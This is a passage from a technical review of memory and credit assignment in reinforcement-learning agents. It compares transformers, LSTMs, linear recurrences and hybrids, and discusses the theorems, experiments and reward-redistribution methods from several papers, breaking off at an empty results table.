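Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, argue that this weakness makes transformers a poor choice for partially observable tasks in general. They start from regular languages, which are the sets of strings that finite automata accept. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state accordingly. For example, the strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, and its automaton has two states.

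Any regular language can be turned into a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the current symbol and the state of an automaton that recognizes the language, and the agent observes only the symbol. Symbols arrive at random until an end marker appears. The agent then chooses "accept" or "reject" and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. The optimal policy is right about every string, so an architecture that can't recognize some regular language can't solve the corresponding POMDP.

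The next premise comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The gates may take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate has a limited number of inputs, but the depth may grow with log n. NC1 contains all of TC0. Complexity theorists widely believe that it also contains problems outside TC0, and the theorem assumes this.

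A transformer resembles a shallow circuit because it processes all symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Lu and colleagues rely on a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that TC0 circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the string length. But some regular languages are NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to them. If a fixed-depth transformer could recognize one of these languages at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So unless the two classes are equal, for any fixed depth and any limit on width that is polynomial in n, there is some string length at which the transformer fails.

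One such language, SYM(5), has an automaton with five states, A to E. The symbol 0 moves it one state forward, and from E back to A. The symbol 1 moves it one state forward from A, B or C, from D back to A, and leaves it in E if it is already there. From D, reading 0 and then 1 leads to E, while reading 1 and then 0 leads to B. The order of the symbols matters, so counting them is not enough. Parity depends only on the number of 1s, which circuits with majority gates can count, so it is in TC0 and this theorem doesn't apply to it.

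For parity, Lu and colleagues use a 2020 lemma by Michael Hahn. If one symbol before the last changes, a softmax transformer's output at the last position changes by at most C/n, where n is the input length and C is a constant that depends on the trained weights. This is because a trained network's attention scores have a limited range, so the attention on any one symbol shrinks as the input gets longer.

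The last premise is that the part of the agent that turns the memory into action values or probabilities is Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size d in its input changes its output by at most C × d, for some fixed C. Ordinary feedforward networks have this property. Two strings that differ in one early symbol have opposite parities, yet the agent's outputs for them differ by at most a constant divided by n. On long enough strings, the agent can't assign 90% probability to "accept" for one and 90% to "reject" for the other.

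This second theorem applies beyond tracking, to any task where, at infinitely many lengths, the correct answer depends on something before the last symbol. It also rules out lookups such as EVEN PAIRS, another of the test languages, which only requires checking whether the first and last symbols match. So the theorem alone can't explain why attention should be worse at tracking than at lookup. The difference is that sharper scores can postpone the failure in a lookup.

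### Experiments with three architectures

Lu and colleagues compared a GPT-style transformer, an LSTM and a Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU). The LRU updates its state by

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of trained complex numbers. Nonlinear layers process the result, but the recurrence itself is linear.

All the networks did well on short strings from the three languages, and all solved EVEN PAIRS at the longest length. The LSTM was clearly best on parity. The transformer was worst on SYM(5), where it failed at medium length and making it larger barely helped. Networks trained on strings of up to 25 symbols were also tested on strings up to 32 symbols longer. The LSTM generalized best, and the LRU beat the transformer on parity and SYM(5). The transformer generalized better than the LRU on EVEN PAIRS, though it too failed as the strings got longer.

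Plots of the networks' internal activations on parity suggest why. The transformer's activations grouped by the current symbol, while the LSTM's and LRU's also reflected whether the count was even or odd. However, the LRU scored only 0.12 and the LSTM 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the hidden states separate, compared with −0.03 for the transformer.

The second set of tasks used simulated walking robots that could observe their positions or their velocities, but not both. Averaged over eight tasks, the LRU scored about 88, the LSTM 75 and the transformer 39, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. With full observations, all three scored between 135 and 140, so the transformer's deficit came from partial observability. Lu and colleagues state that both recurrent networks beat the transformer on all eight tasks, but by their own scores only the LRU did, and the LSTM did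 worse than the transformer on three.

The theorems don't explain these robot results well. An agent that sees only positions can estimate its velocity by looking up the last few observations and subtracting, and the transformer had a window of 64 steps. Yet it averaged only 50 on the four positions-only tasks, against 105 for the LRU. More likely, the transformer is harder to train for this purpose. In a supervised test without reinforcement learning, it also made larger errors than the recurrent networks when predicting the robot's state from recorded observations.

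The ranking changed on lookup tasks, where the transformer and the LRU both did far better than the LSTM. These tasks were the Passive T-Maze and Passive Visual Match, in which the agent has to remember a color while picking apples. Only the transformer solved the longest T-Maze, while the LRU did best on Passive Visual Match.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems describe what happens as strings grow without limit, and neither gives the length at which a particular network fails. An agent whose episodes last 100 steps may never reach that length, and the gated transformer did well on the short Rune T-Maze. The theorems also require a perfect policy. In the POMDP built from a language of 0s and 1s, if the end marker has a probability of one third at each step, only about one string in 25,000 reaches 25 symbols. A policy that fails on all of those strings would lose almost no reward.

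Greedy policies don't satisfy the Lipschitz condition, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a difference of 1/n between two values can be enough to change its choice. Other researchers have constructed a transformer that recognizes parity using such a difference. The experiments on regular languages used DQN, which acts greedily once trained, so the second theorem doesn't strictly apply to those agents. But errors in the learned value estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

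An agent that sees its own past actions could also use them as external memory, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' work. In the parity POMDP, actions before the end marker have no effect, so the agent could choose "accept" whenever the count so far is even. It could then read its last action and the symbol that came with it, and update the answer with one flip. In Lu and colleagues' tests on regular languages, the networks received only the observations, and no reward would have directly taught them to store the answer in their actions.

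Many memory tasks need only lookup. Lu and colleagues sort tasks into three levels. Tasks that require a few past records and some simple logic are easier than TC0 and suit transformers. Tasks in which the agent must infer its position from its past movements are at the middle level. The third level is NC1-complete, and Lu and colleagues know of no existing POMDP with discrete states that belongs there. The circuit theorem therefore applies to tasks that agents could face, but not to the usual benchmarks.

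### Why linear recurrence can follow a belief

The LRU's success is surprising because the Bayesian belief update is not linear. Zhao and colleagues explain when this doesn't matter. They take logarithms of the belief update and drop the normalization:

wₖ = log(T exp(wₖ₋₁)) + log(Eᵀyₖ)

The vector wₖ has one entry for each hidden state, and its softmax is the belief. T contains the transition probabilities. The last term is the log-probability of the current observation yₖ in each state, and adding this new evidence is a linear operation. The first term is nonlinear because the probabilities of states that can lead to the same next state add up, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

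If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, there is nothing to add up. The transition only rearranges the entries, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

wₖ = Pwₖ₋₁ + log(Eᵀyₖ)

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders a vector. This linear memory reproduces the log-belief exactly, with one number per hidden state. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to deterministic, action-free worlds where some states merge, but the memory's input network then needs several recent observations and the time step.

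Suppose a hidden state switches between A and B at every step, and each observation of it is correct 90% of the time. Let ℓ be the log-odds of A over B. At each step, ℓ changes sign because the states swap, and the observation then adds or subtracts ln 9, which is about 2.2. If the agent starts with even odds and observes A, B and A, ℓ becomes 2.2, then −4.4, then 6.6. The probability of A is then 0.999, although each observation is 90% reliable.

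When the agent's actions affect the state, each action has its own matrix P. A linear memory whose matrix depends on its input can also solve parity, by swapping two entries at every 1 and leaving them in place at every 0. The LRU uses the same matrix at every step, so it can accumulate a count but can't flip a bit only when the input is 1. This may be why it did worse than the LSTM on parity.

### The forgetting rate

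A filter that adds up all past evidence recovers slowly when the world departs from its usual pattern. After 100 correct observations in the example above, ℓ has a magnitude of about 220. If the state then fails to alternate once, the filter assigns high probability to the wrong state until about 100 more observations have cancelled the old evidence.

Zhao and colleagues model such a world as T = D + εQ, where D is deterministic and ε sets how often irregular transitions occur. Their adaptive logit filter (ALF) discounts old evidence. If no states merge, it is

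wₖ = (1 − δ)Pwₖ₋₁ + δ log(Eᵀyₖ)

The forgetting rate δ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the filter ignores all new observations, and at 1 it uses only the latest one. In between, it averages over roughly the last 1/δ steps. That window must be long enough to average out noisy observations, but much shorter than the usual time between irregular transitions, which is about 1/ε. Formally, δ and ε/δ must both approach zero as ε does. The long-run probability that the filter's top-ranked state is wrong then also approaches zero.

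If δ is proportional to 1/log(1/ε), with a small enough constant, the error is at most of order ε log(1/ε), the same rate as for the optimal nonlinear filter. Roughly, irregular transitions happen at rate ε, and the filter takes about log(1/ε) steps to recover from each one. Zhao and colleagues used δ = 0.7/log(1/ε) in a simulation of the alternating example. For ε = 0.01, this gives δ = 0.15, so the memory spans about seven steps, while irregular transitions are about 100 steps apart.

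The guarantee covers only the most probable state. ALF averages evidence instead of adding it up, so if the log-odds in this example start at zero, they can't exceed 2.2, and softmax never gives a probability above 0.9, however many observations agree. A policy network can rescale these numbers, but they are not the exact belief. With actions, the theorem also requires that no two states have the same observation probabilities, which excludes worlds with identical-looking squares, such as Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four.

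Zhao and colleagues then trained PPO agents in RingWorld, a ring of 12 positions with two goal states and three traps. The agent moves one or two steps in either direction and sometimes slips or overshoots. It observes only a noisy signal of which of four beacons is strongest. The exact belief gave the best returns, and ALF also learned quickly and did well. Both filters were built from knowledge of the environment. A learned version of ALF with 12 units did as well as an S5 memory with 256 units, but neither matched the exact belief or the original ALF.

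These results cover worlds that are nearly deterministic. At the other extreme, if the two-state example switches at random with probability 0.5, past observations contain no information about the present state, so no memory can help. The cases in between remain an open question. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) cites experiments in reinforcement learning and language modeling where standard linear recurrent models did poorly on tasks that required reasoning about uncertainty.

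A recurrence doesn't need training if the task is mostly recall. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze GRUs and LRUs at their random initial weights and trained only the rest of the agent. These agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps and were competitive with fully trained ones on most tasks. A random recurrence mixes past inputs into its state, and the rest of the agent can learn to recover them. Tracking may be more demanding. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks.

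### Compressed memory in world models

A world model predicts what an agent will observe if it takes certain actions. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) gave a small transformer-based world model 20 kinds of memory, each combining one of four ways to store the past with one of five ways to feed it back into the network. They used recorded episodes from Memory Maze, a 3D navigation environment with random wall colors and object positions.

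The cache kept the last ten encoded frames without compression. The three compressed memories were Mamba, which is a linear recurrent network with input-dependent forgetting, a small network called Titans that updates its own weights at every step, and the mLSTM. The mLSTM stores its memory in a matrix C:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here k and v are a key and a value, as in attention, and f and i are forget and input gates. Multiplying C by a query q gives the sum of all past values, each weighted by how well its key matches q and by how much of it remains after fading. This is attention without the softmax, computed from a state of fixed size. The mLSTM also rescales the result to keep it stable.

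The table shows the structural similarity between predicted and real images, where 1 means identical, with standard errors over three training runs. "Prepended" memories go in front of the transformer's input, where it can attend to them, while "added" memories go directly into its internal activations.

| Memory | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
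| Cache, prepended | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.06 |
| mLSTM, prepended | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| mLSTM, added | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.02 |

At 10 steps, the two mLSTM versions beat the cache, even though the cache stores exact copies. At 50 steps, two Titans versions had the lowest errors in the model's internal representation and the added mLSTM still gave the best images, but the prepended mLSTM did worse than the model without memory. How the network receives a memory can therefore matter as much as how it stores that memory. Compared with the model without memory, the added mLSTM needed 75% more training computation, the prepended cache 164% more, and the prepended mLSTM 238% more.

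Laird and Clark conclude that learned compression can be better than raw storage. But their cache gave exact access to only the ten most recent frames, while the mLSTM's state could carry information from much earlier. The margins are also small relative to the standard errors. It isn't entirely clear what the test measured, because in the main text the model sees a sequence and then reproduces it from memory, while in the appendix it sees nine frames and predicts what comes next.

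Laird and Clark suggest that the mLSTM benefits from its forget gate, which favors recent frames, and from a matrix that can combine information across channels. Compression alone doesn't explain its lead, since Mamba also compresses and mostly did no better than no memory. Making Mamba's state four times as large didn't help. Favoring recent frames is suited to predicting the next image, but it could hurt an agent that has to remember an old cue. Laird and Clark didn't train a policy or measure reward, so their results don't show which memory would help an agent act.

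### Combining attention and recurrence

*Beyond Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of linear attention on a robot that has to find a named object in an unfamiliar building. The agents learned first by imitation and then with PPO, and all the networks used the same image and text encoders. The GRU agent succeeded in 26.7% of episodes and the best transformer baseline in 30.1%. Plain linear attention, which only adds new key-value pairs to a matrix, was barely better than the transformer.

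DeltaNet reached 33.9% with a different update. It first reads the value that its matrix S already returns for the new key k, and then writes only the difference:

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

If the key k has length 1 and β = 1, a later query with the same key returns exactly v, so the new value has replaced the old one. Values stored under keys at right angles to k don't change. Gated DeltaNet, which also lets old content fade, reached 34.6%, and a version with four such matrices per head reached 36.4%. In these gated versions, β stays between 0 and 1, so the update can shrink the content stored under a key but can't reverse its sign, which tracking parity would require.

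The recurrent agents improved when Zhang and colleagues lengthened the training window from 100 to 500 steps, but the transformer did not. With the longer window, the agents also collected more experience before each update, so the window's length alone may not explain the improvement.

Other designs keep ordinary attention for lookup and add a recurrent part. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the language model Qwen3.5, in which a quarter of the layers use full attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet with a fixed-size state. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) uses separate transformers for recent and older steps. The first attends over a short working memory. When this memory is full, the second compresses the older steps and the previous long-term memory into a fixed number of vectors, and a gate then sets how much of the long-term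 memory to update.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QHyer*, compared such a hybrid with each of its parts. Their agent learns from recorded data to reach given goals, and runs attention and Mamba side by side:

y = α y_attention + (1 − α) y_Mamba

The gate α depends on the input. One dataset came from a demonstrator whose actions depended on the past, and the other from a demonstrator who acted on the current state alone. The table shows success rates on a single-cube task, averaged over four training runs.

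| Demonstrator's actions depend on | Attention only | Mamba only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| The current state | 60% | 91% | 95% |

The gate gave attention an average weight of 0.57 on the first dataset and 0.42 on the second, so the agent relied more on attention when the history mattered more. The hybrid's lead over Mamba alone is four percentage points on each dataset, about the same as the reported variation of four to five points between runs. Even on the first dataset, most of the improvement over attention alone came from the recurrent part.

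## Remembering the past versus knowing which action earned the reward

In the classic T-Maze, the agent sees the road sign whatever it does, because the sign stands at the starting point. If the sign stood around a corner, the agent would have to learn to go and look at it, even though looking earns no reward until the end of the episode. An agent with a perfect memory could still fail this task, because it might never see the sign.

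Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Ni and colleagues separated it from memory by defining a length for each and building two mazes that require the same memory but very different credit assignment.

### Memory length and credit assignment length

Memory length is the number of recent steps of history that matter, and it depends on what the agent has to predict or decide. The reward memory length, m_reward, is the smallest n for which the last n steps predict the next reward as well as the whole history does. The transition memory length, m_transit, is the same for the next observation. A policy's own memory length, l_mem, is the number of recent steps that affect its actions, and l_value is the number that affect its expected return. Ni and colleagues prove that for an optimal policy that uses as little history as possible,

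l_mem ≤ l_value ≤ max(m_reward, m_transit)

The first inequality holds because an agent can act optimally by always picking the action with the highest value. If the values depend only on the last n steps, so does the choice. For the second, let m be the larger of the two prediction lengths. The value is a sum of expected future rewards, so it depends only on the last m steps and any older steps that the policy will use later. By the next step, the policy's window of l_mem steps includes one new observation, so it reaches back at most l_mem − 1 steps from now. So l_value ≤ max(m, l_mem − 1). Since l_mem ≤ l_value and l_mem > l_mem − 1, both l_mem and l_value are at most m.

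The bound can be far higher than l_mem. In one POPGym task, the agent earns rewards by repeating the first card it saw, up to 831 steps earlier. Predicting the reward requires remembering the first card, but the agent can act perfectly by copying its own previous action, so l_mem is only 2.

Credit assignment length is the number of steps before a better action yields a higher total reward. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. An action is best at h if it has the highest expected full return. The credit assignment length at h is the smallest n for which a best action has a higher Gₙ than every action that isn't best. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest length at any history it encounters, and a task's is the smallest length of any of its optimal policies.

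In Q-learning and similar methods, each update moves information about a reward back by one step. If an action leads to a reward n steps later, the agent needs about n successive updates to learn this.

The table gives Ni and colleagues' estimates for several tasks, worked out by hand from the task descriptions. T is the number of steps in an episode.

| Task | Largest T | Memory an optimal policy needs | Credit assignment length |
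|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | T | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | T | T |
| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | T | at most 18 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | T |
| Ballet with eight dances | 1,024 | at least 464 | short |
| Robots with hidden velocities | 1,000 | 2 | short |

### Two mazes that differ by one step

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the square that shows where the goal is. It has just enough time to walk to the junction and turn. Whenever it falls behind schedule, it immediately loses 1/(T − 1), and the correct turn earns 1. Every mistake therefore lowers the next reward, so the credit assignment length is 1.

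In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one square to the right of the cue. It has to step left to see the cue and then walk to the junction. The step left brings no immediate reward or penalty, and its benefit appears only in the last reward. An agent that skips it can still reach the junction without a penalty, but has to guess, so its expected return is 0.5 instead of 1.

Ni and colleagues used a version of DQN to train an LSTM and a small GPT-2-style transformer on both mazes, with ten runs per setting. Both networks had layers of 128 units, and the transformer's window covered the whole episode. In the passive maze, the transformer solved the task at every memory length from 50 to 1,500. The LSTM began to fail at 250, where its return fell below 0.5. An agent that forgets the cue can still earn 0.5 by walking down the corridor and guessing, so the LSTM must also have failed to learn the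 walk reliably.

In the active maze, both agents failed at length 250. The transformer did better than the LSTM at lengths around 100, so it improved credit assignment somewhat, but the advantage disappeared in longer mazes. Ni and colleagues conclude that memory wasn't the obstacle, because the same transformer could remember a cue for much longer in the passive maze.

### Images, extra layers and hidden velocities

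The results with images were less clear. In Passive Visual Match, beyond a memory length of 120, the transformer chose the remembered color slightly more often than the LSTM, but both were close to the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The transformer collected many more apples, which requires only short-term memory. Longer episodes contain more apples, so the reward for remembering the color is a smaller part of the total and harder to learn from.

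Key-to-Door is the corresponding test of credit assignment. The agent has to pick up a key, collect apples and then open a door. It needs hardly any memory to act well, since walking to the door is the right choice with or without the key. But picking up the key earns no reward until the end. Both agents again had low success rates at length 250.

More layers helped the transformer at moderate lengths, up to 100 in the Active T-Maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, but not at longer ones. Four layers did about as well as two, or worse. Extra layers made little difference to the LSTM.

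Ni and colleagues also used robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, like those of Lu and colleagues. These tasks need only short memories and give frequent rewards. The transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM on most of them. This agrees with earlier results on POPGym, where PPO agents needed less experience to learn with a GRU than with a transformer.

That slowness doesn't seem to be inherent in transformers. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) trained a transformer agent that reuses old experience and learns with many discount factors at once. On nine POPGym tasks that depend heavily on recall, it scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a GRU baseline with a different learning algorithm scored 0.19. A simpler version of the transformer agent did much worse across the suite, and its learning collapsed in 9 of 39 environments, so the details of training matter a great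 deal in such comparisons.

### Why the Active T-Maze is hard

Besides the number of updates, discounting may contribute to the transformer's failure in the active maze. Ni and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. Seeing the cue raises the expected final reward by 0.5, but discounted to the first step, that gain is only 0.18 in a 100-step episode and 0.04 in a 250-step episode. The agent has to detect this small difference despite the errors in its value estimates.

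Another possible explanation is insufficient exploration. Ni and colleagues rule this out because the agents reached the junction, but an agent can reach the junction without seeing the cue. In the 500-step maze, the probability of a random action fell to 1/500 per step early in training. With four possible actions, an agent that preferred a different first move would then step left, towards the cue, in only one episode in 2,000 on average. The whole run lasted 4,000 episodes.

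Grigsby and colleagues repeated the test with a different learning algorithm. Their transformer solved the passive maze at 10,000 steps, the limit of their graphics card's memory, after they made two changes. They reduced random actions in the middle of the corridor, where one wrong step ruins the episode, and changed the penalty so that it stayed informative after a mistake. Both changes concern exploration and reward, so the original maze did not test memory alone at such lengths. In the active maze, they report no significant improvement from the transformer. They agree with Ni and colleagues that the choice of sequence model doesn't change how a learning algorithm passes reward information back in time. Many of their discount factors were above 0.99, so heavy discounting is unlikely to be the only problem.

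Some researchers also use "credit assignment" for the path that error signals take through a network. *Memo* (2025) compared two agents in a 2,000-step T-Maze in which they could only move forward. One attends directly to its accumulated memories, and the other passes its memory on recurrently. The recurrent agent learned much less stably and never held the maximum reward for three checkpoints in a row. The paper's explanation is that direct attention lets errors at late steps adjust early memories, which helps an agent learn what to store. But no early action affects the outcome in this maze, so in Ni and colleagues' terms it tests memory rather than credit assignment.

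Attention can also assign credit to actions if the agent has a suitable model of its environment. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), the agent improves its policy by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return. In most world models, this calculation passes through every predicted state between the action and the reward. A transformer that predicts states directly from the sequence of actions gives it a much shorter path. On eight control tasks, such transformers gave better policy gradients than recurrent or memory-free models. Attention alone was not enough, because transformers that also took past states as input lost the short path. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, who studied only small transformers that learned online and without a world model.

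### Sending value back through a memory read

An agent at a locked door may recall picking up a key. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses memory reads like this to decide which earlier steps deserve credit. Its tasks take place in a 3D world and have three phases. The agent has five seconds to find something or trigger an event, spends 30 seconds collecting apples, and then receives a reward that depends on the first phase. It takes 15 steps per second, so the apple phase separates the first phase from the reward by 450 steps.

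The apples do more than add delay. Each of 120 squares has an apple with probability 0.3, and each apple is worth 5 points. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. In the color-matching task, a correct choice at the end earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 1. If the agent judges its early actions by everything that follows, the variation in apples hides this difference of 9 points. Hung and colleagues express the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio for the update to early behavior:

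SNR ≈ S / (A·C + B)

Here S is the squared size of the average update, A is the variance of the apple rewards, C is a factor that doesn't depend on rewards, and B is the noise that would remain without apples. Discounting reduces the noise but also removes the signal. With γ = 0.96, a reward 450 steps away shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of its size.

The agent stores a compressed record of every step in its own slot. Three read heads search the slots by content, each with a sharpness factor β as in the Neural Turing Machine. At the end of an episode, the algorithm, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), looks for periods in which β exceeded 2 and takes the strongest read in each, at step t′. It then changes the reward of every step t that came more than 1/(1 − γ) steps earlier, which is 25 steps here:

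rₜ ← rₜ + α wₜ′(t) V̂ₜ′₊₁

The weight wₜ′(t) is the share of the read's attention that went to step t. V̂ₜ′₊₁ is the agent's value estimate at the next step, the first estimate that takes the read into account, and α is 0.9. If the value estimate is 10 and the weight on step 40 is 0.8, the algorithm adds 7.2 to the reward at step 40. The agent then learns from the altered rewards in the usual way, as if finding the key had earned an immediate reward.

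In Active Visual Match, the agent must search two rooms for a colored square and choose the same color after the apple phase. Only the TVT agent learned to search. The same agent without value transport sometimes saw the color by accident, so it scored about 4.5 in the last phase, compared with an average of 3.25 for choosing randomly among the four squares. When the apple rewards were removed, the agent without value transport could solve the task if its discount factor was close enough to 1, but it still learned more slowly than the TVT agent did with apple rewards.

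The TVT agent also solved a 3D version of Key-to-Door. At the door, it had learned to read its memory of the first phase because the key determines how much reward to expect. If that memory includes a key, the agent predicts a high value, which TVT credits to the steps around the pickup. Otherwise, the predicted value is low and there is little to credit. An LSTM without external memory could solve the same task when the apple rewards varied little, which suggests that reward noise was a bigger obstacle than memory.

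Value can also be transported in stages. In a five-phase task, the agent had to pick up a key in the first phase, use it in the third to open a door and see a color, and match that color in the last. Value moved from the last phase to the third and from there to the first. In another task, the agent had to touch three objects to learn which were good and which were bad. The TVT agent usually touched all three, while the agent without transport touched about one. All these results come from five training runs per agent.

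### When the read finds the wrong record

TVT has no way to check whether a recalled event caused the reward. It sends back the whole predicted value, even if most of that value is unrelated to the recalled step. The three heads also act independently, so together they can add as much as 2.7 times the predicted value.

The threshold on β offers limited protection, because β measures how sharply the agent focuses a read, not whether the read found the right record. Each head keeps its 50 best matches. If the right record has a similarity of 1 and the other 49 have 0, then at β = 2 the right record gets only 13% of the weight, and the rest of the value goes to the other records. Hung and colleagues found much more focused reads in the trained agents they examined, but an agent early in training may not have learned to focus its reads yet.

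Misplaced value does the most harm when it depends on the agent's actions. If the same bonus arrives at a step whatever the agent does there, the value function learns to predict it, and the bonus adds mostly noise. But if the agent often recalls a striking object that it stopped to look at, stopping earns a bonus, and the agent learns to stop more often even if stopping is useless.

Hung and colleagues added a small penalty for reads above the threshold to discourage unnecessary transport, then tested the agent on three tasks that ordinary discounted learning handles well. In the mushroom-collecting task, the agent matched one without transport. Its final score was somewhat lower when it had to return to a hidden goal, and it learned more slowly and finished lower when it had to associate images with directions. The main text reports a slight loss on only one task, but the supplementary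 results show both losses.

### Other ways to move credit

One safeguard is to move reward between steps without changing its total. RUDDER, from the same year as TVT, trains an LSTM to predict the final return after each step and uses the change in prediction as that step's new reward. If picking up a key raises the prediction from 2 to 9, the reward for that step is 7. The changes add up to the final prediction, so if that prediction is accurate, the episode's total reward stays the same. Individual rewards can still be misplaced if the LSTM's prediction responds to the wrong events. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) also keeps the total fixed, but redistributes the reward using a graph of explanatory links between events.

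*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns which earlier states predict later rewards and gives credit directly to those states, skipping the steps between. With this method added, an existing agent reached human performance on the Atari game Skiing, which it couldn't learn otherwise.

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tests for causes more directly. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts the agent controls. It then gives credit only to decisions that affect those parts. In a small, fully observable task about repairing watches, the first decision determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, the method needed 1,532 episodes on average to reach about 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER needed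 3,327.

Such a test isn't practical for a language-model agent that works through text. For AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, Selvakumar instead marks tool calls that change something and distributes credit by their similarity to marked steps in an episodic memory. The success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but this could be chance because each method had only one training run.

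*AttnSR* (2026) uses the attention of the language model itself. After an episode, the method measures how much each step attended to earlier actions and observations. It starts at the last step and follows these links backward, so that a step can earn credit by influencing an intermediate one. It also shifts some weight away from recent steps, which tend to attract attention whether or not they matter. Step k then receives an extra reward of

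sₖ = 0.25 · C · (R − R̄) · pₖ

Here pₖ is the step's share of the traced attention, R is the outcome and R̄ is a running average of past outcomes. C lies between 0 and 1 and is low when attention to earlier steps is weak, evenly spread or inconsistent across layers. The extra rewards never add up to more than 0.25 in size, which limits the damage from an uninformative attention pattern. In an episode that does worse than average, the steps with the most attention receive the largest penalties. Unlike RUDDER, the method changes the total reward, so it can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

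On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%, or from 250 to 266 of 274 tasks. Success rose from 28.6% to 30.9% on simulated science experiments and from 40.2% to 41.0% on online shopping, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The shopping episodes were short, so there was less delay between action and reward to overcome.

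A control that simply gave later steps more reward reached 92.3% on ALFWorld. It also lacked the confidence factor C, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Another method, in which a language model judges each step, solved 265 tasks, one fewer than *AttnSR*. Each figure comes from a single training run.

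## Learning what to store and retrieve from reward

An agent with a trainable memory has to learn what to write and what to read from the same reward that teaches it how to act. A read helps only if the right record is in memory, and a write helps only if a later read retrieves it. Suppose an agent in the Passive T-Maze stores the road sign in usable form with probability p, retrieves it with probability q, and guesses whenever either step fails. Its expected return is then

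0.5 + 0.5pq

The gain from better writing is proportional to q, and the gain from better reading is proportional to p. If p and q both start at 0.1, writing and reading each get only a tenth of the learning signal they would get if the other already worked perfectly.

The training data also change as the agent learns. As its policy improves, the agent visits new places and reaches the junction after a different number of steps. Updates to the image network change the vectors the agent stores, so a read that used to work may stop working.

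Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, point to a further obstacle. The standard policy-gradient update is

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The learner changes the weights θ so that actions followed by a high return Rₜ become more likely. To save computation, most learners carry the gradient back through only a limited number of steps. If the agent saw the sign earlier than that, the gradient from the turn at the junction doesn't reach the step where the agent stored the sign.

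### A transformer that starts out reactive

Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard transformer often did no better than random actions. Each of its layers adds the output of attention to the layer's input E and normalizes the sum, which means rescaling each vector to a standard mean and variance. It then does the same with a small feedforward network f:

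Y = Norm(E + Attention(E))

E′ = Norm(Y + f(Y))

Their gated transformer (GTrXL) normalizes only what goes into attention and f, and it replaces the two additions with gates:

Y = g₁(E, ReLU(Attention(Norm([M, E]))))

E′ = g₂(Y, ReLU(f(Norm(Y))))

M is the cache, which receives no gradients, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each gate works like a GRU, except that it combines the input and output of a module instead of an old and a new time step. With x as the module's input and y as its output,

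r = σ(W₁y + U₁x)

z = σ(W₂y + U₂x − b)

ĥ = tanh(W₃y + U₃(r ⊙ x))

g(x, y) = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ ĥ

The bias b starts at 2. If the other terms in z start near zero, z is about 0.12 and the gate passes on 88% of x. With b = 0, it would pass on only half. A four-layer network has eight gates, so about 36% of the original signal would get through with b = 2 and 0.4% with b = 0, ignoring what the candidates ĥ contribute. An agent that starts with b = 2 acts mostly on the current observation at first. Parisotto and colleagues argue that this helps because an agent has to learn to walk before it can benefit from remembering where it has walked.

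They trained 12-layer networks on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, for 10 billion steps. They used V-MPO, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns from recent experience. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a human player. The last column shows how often the training loss grew without limit on a separate maze task, where they tried 25 combinations of training settings for each network.

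| Memory model | DMLab-30 score | Parameters (millions) | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
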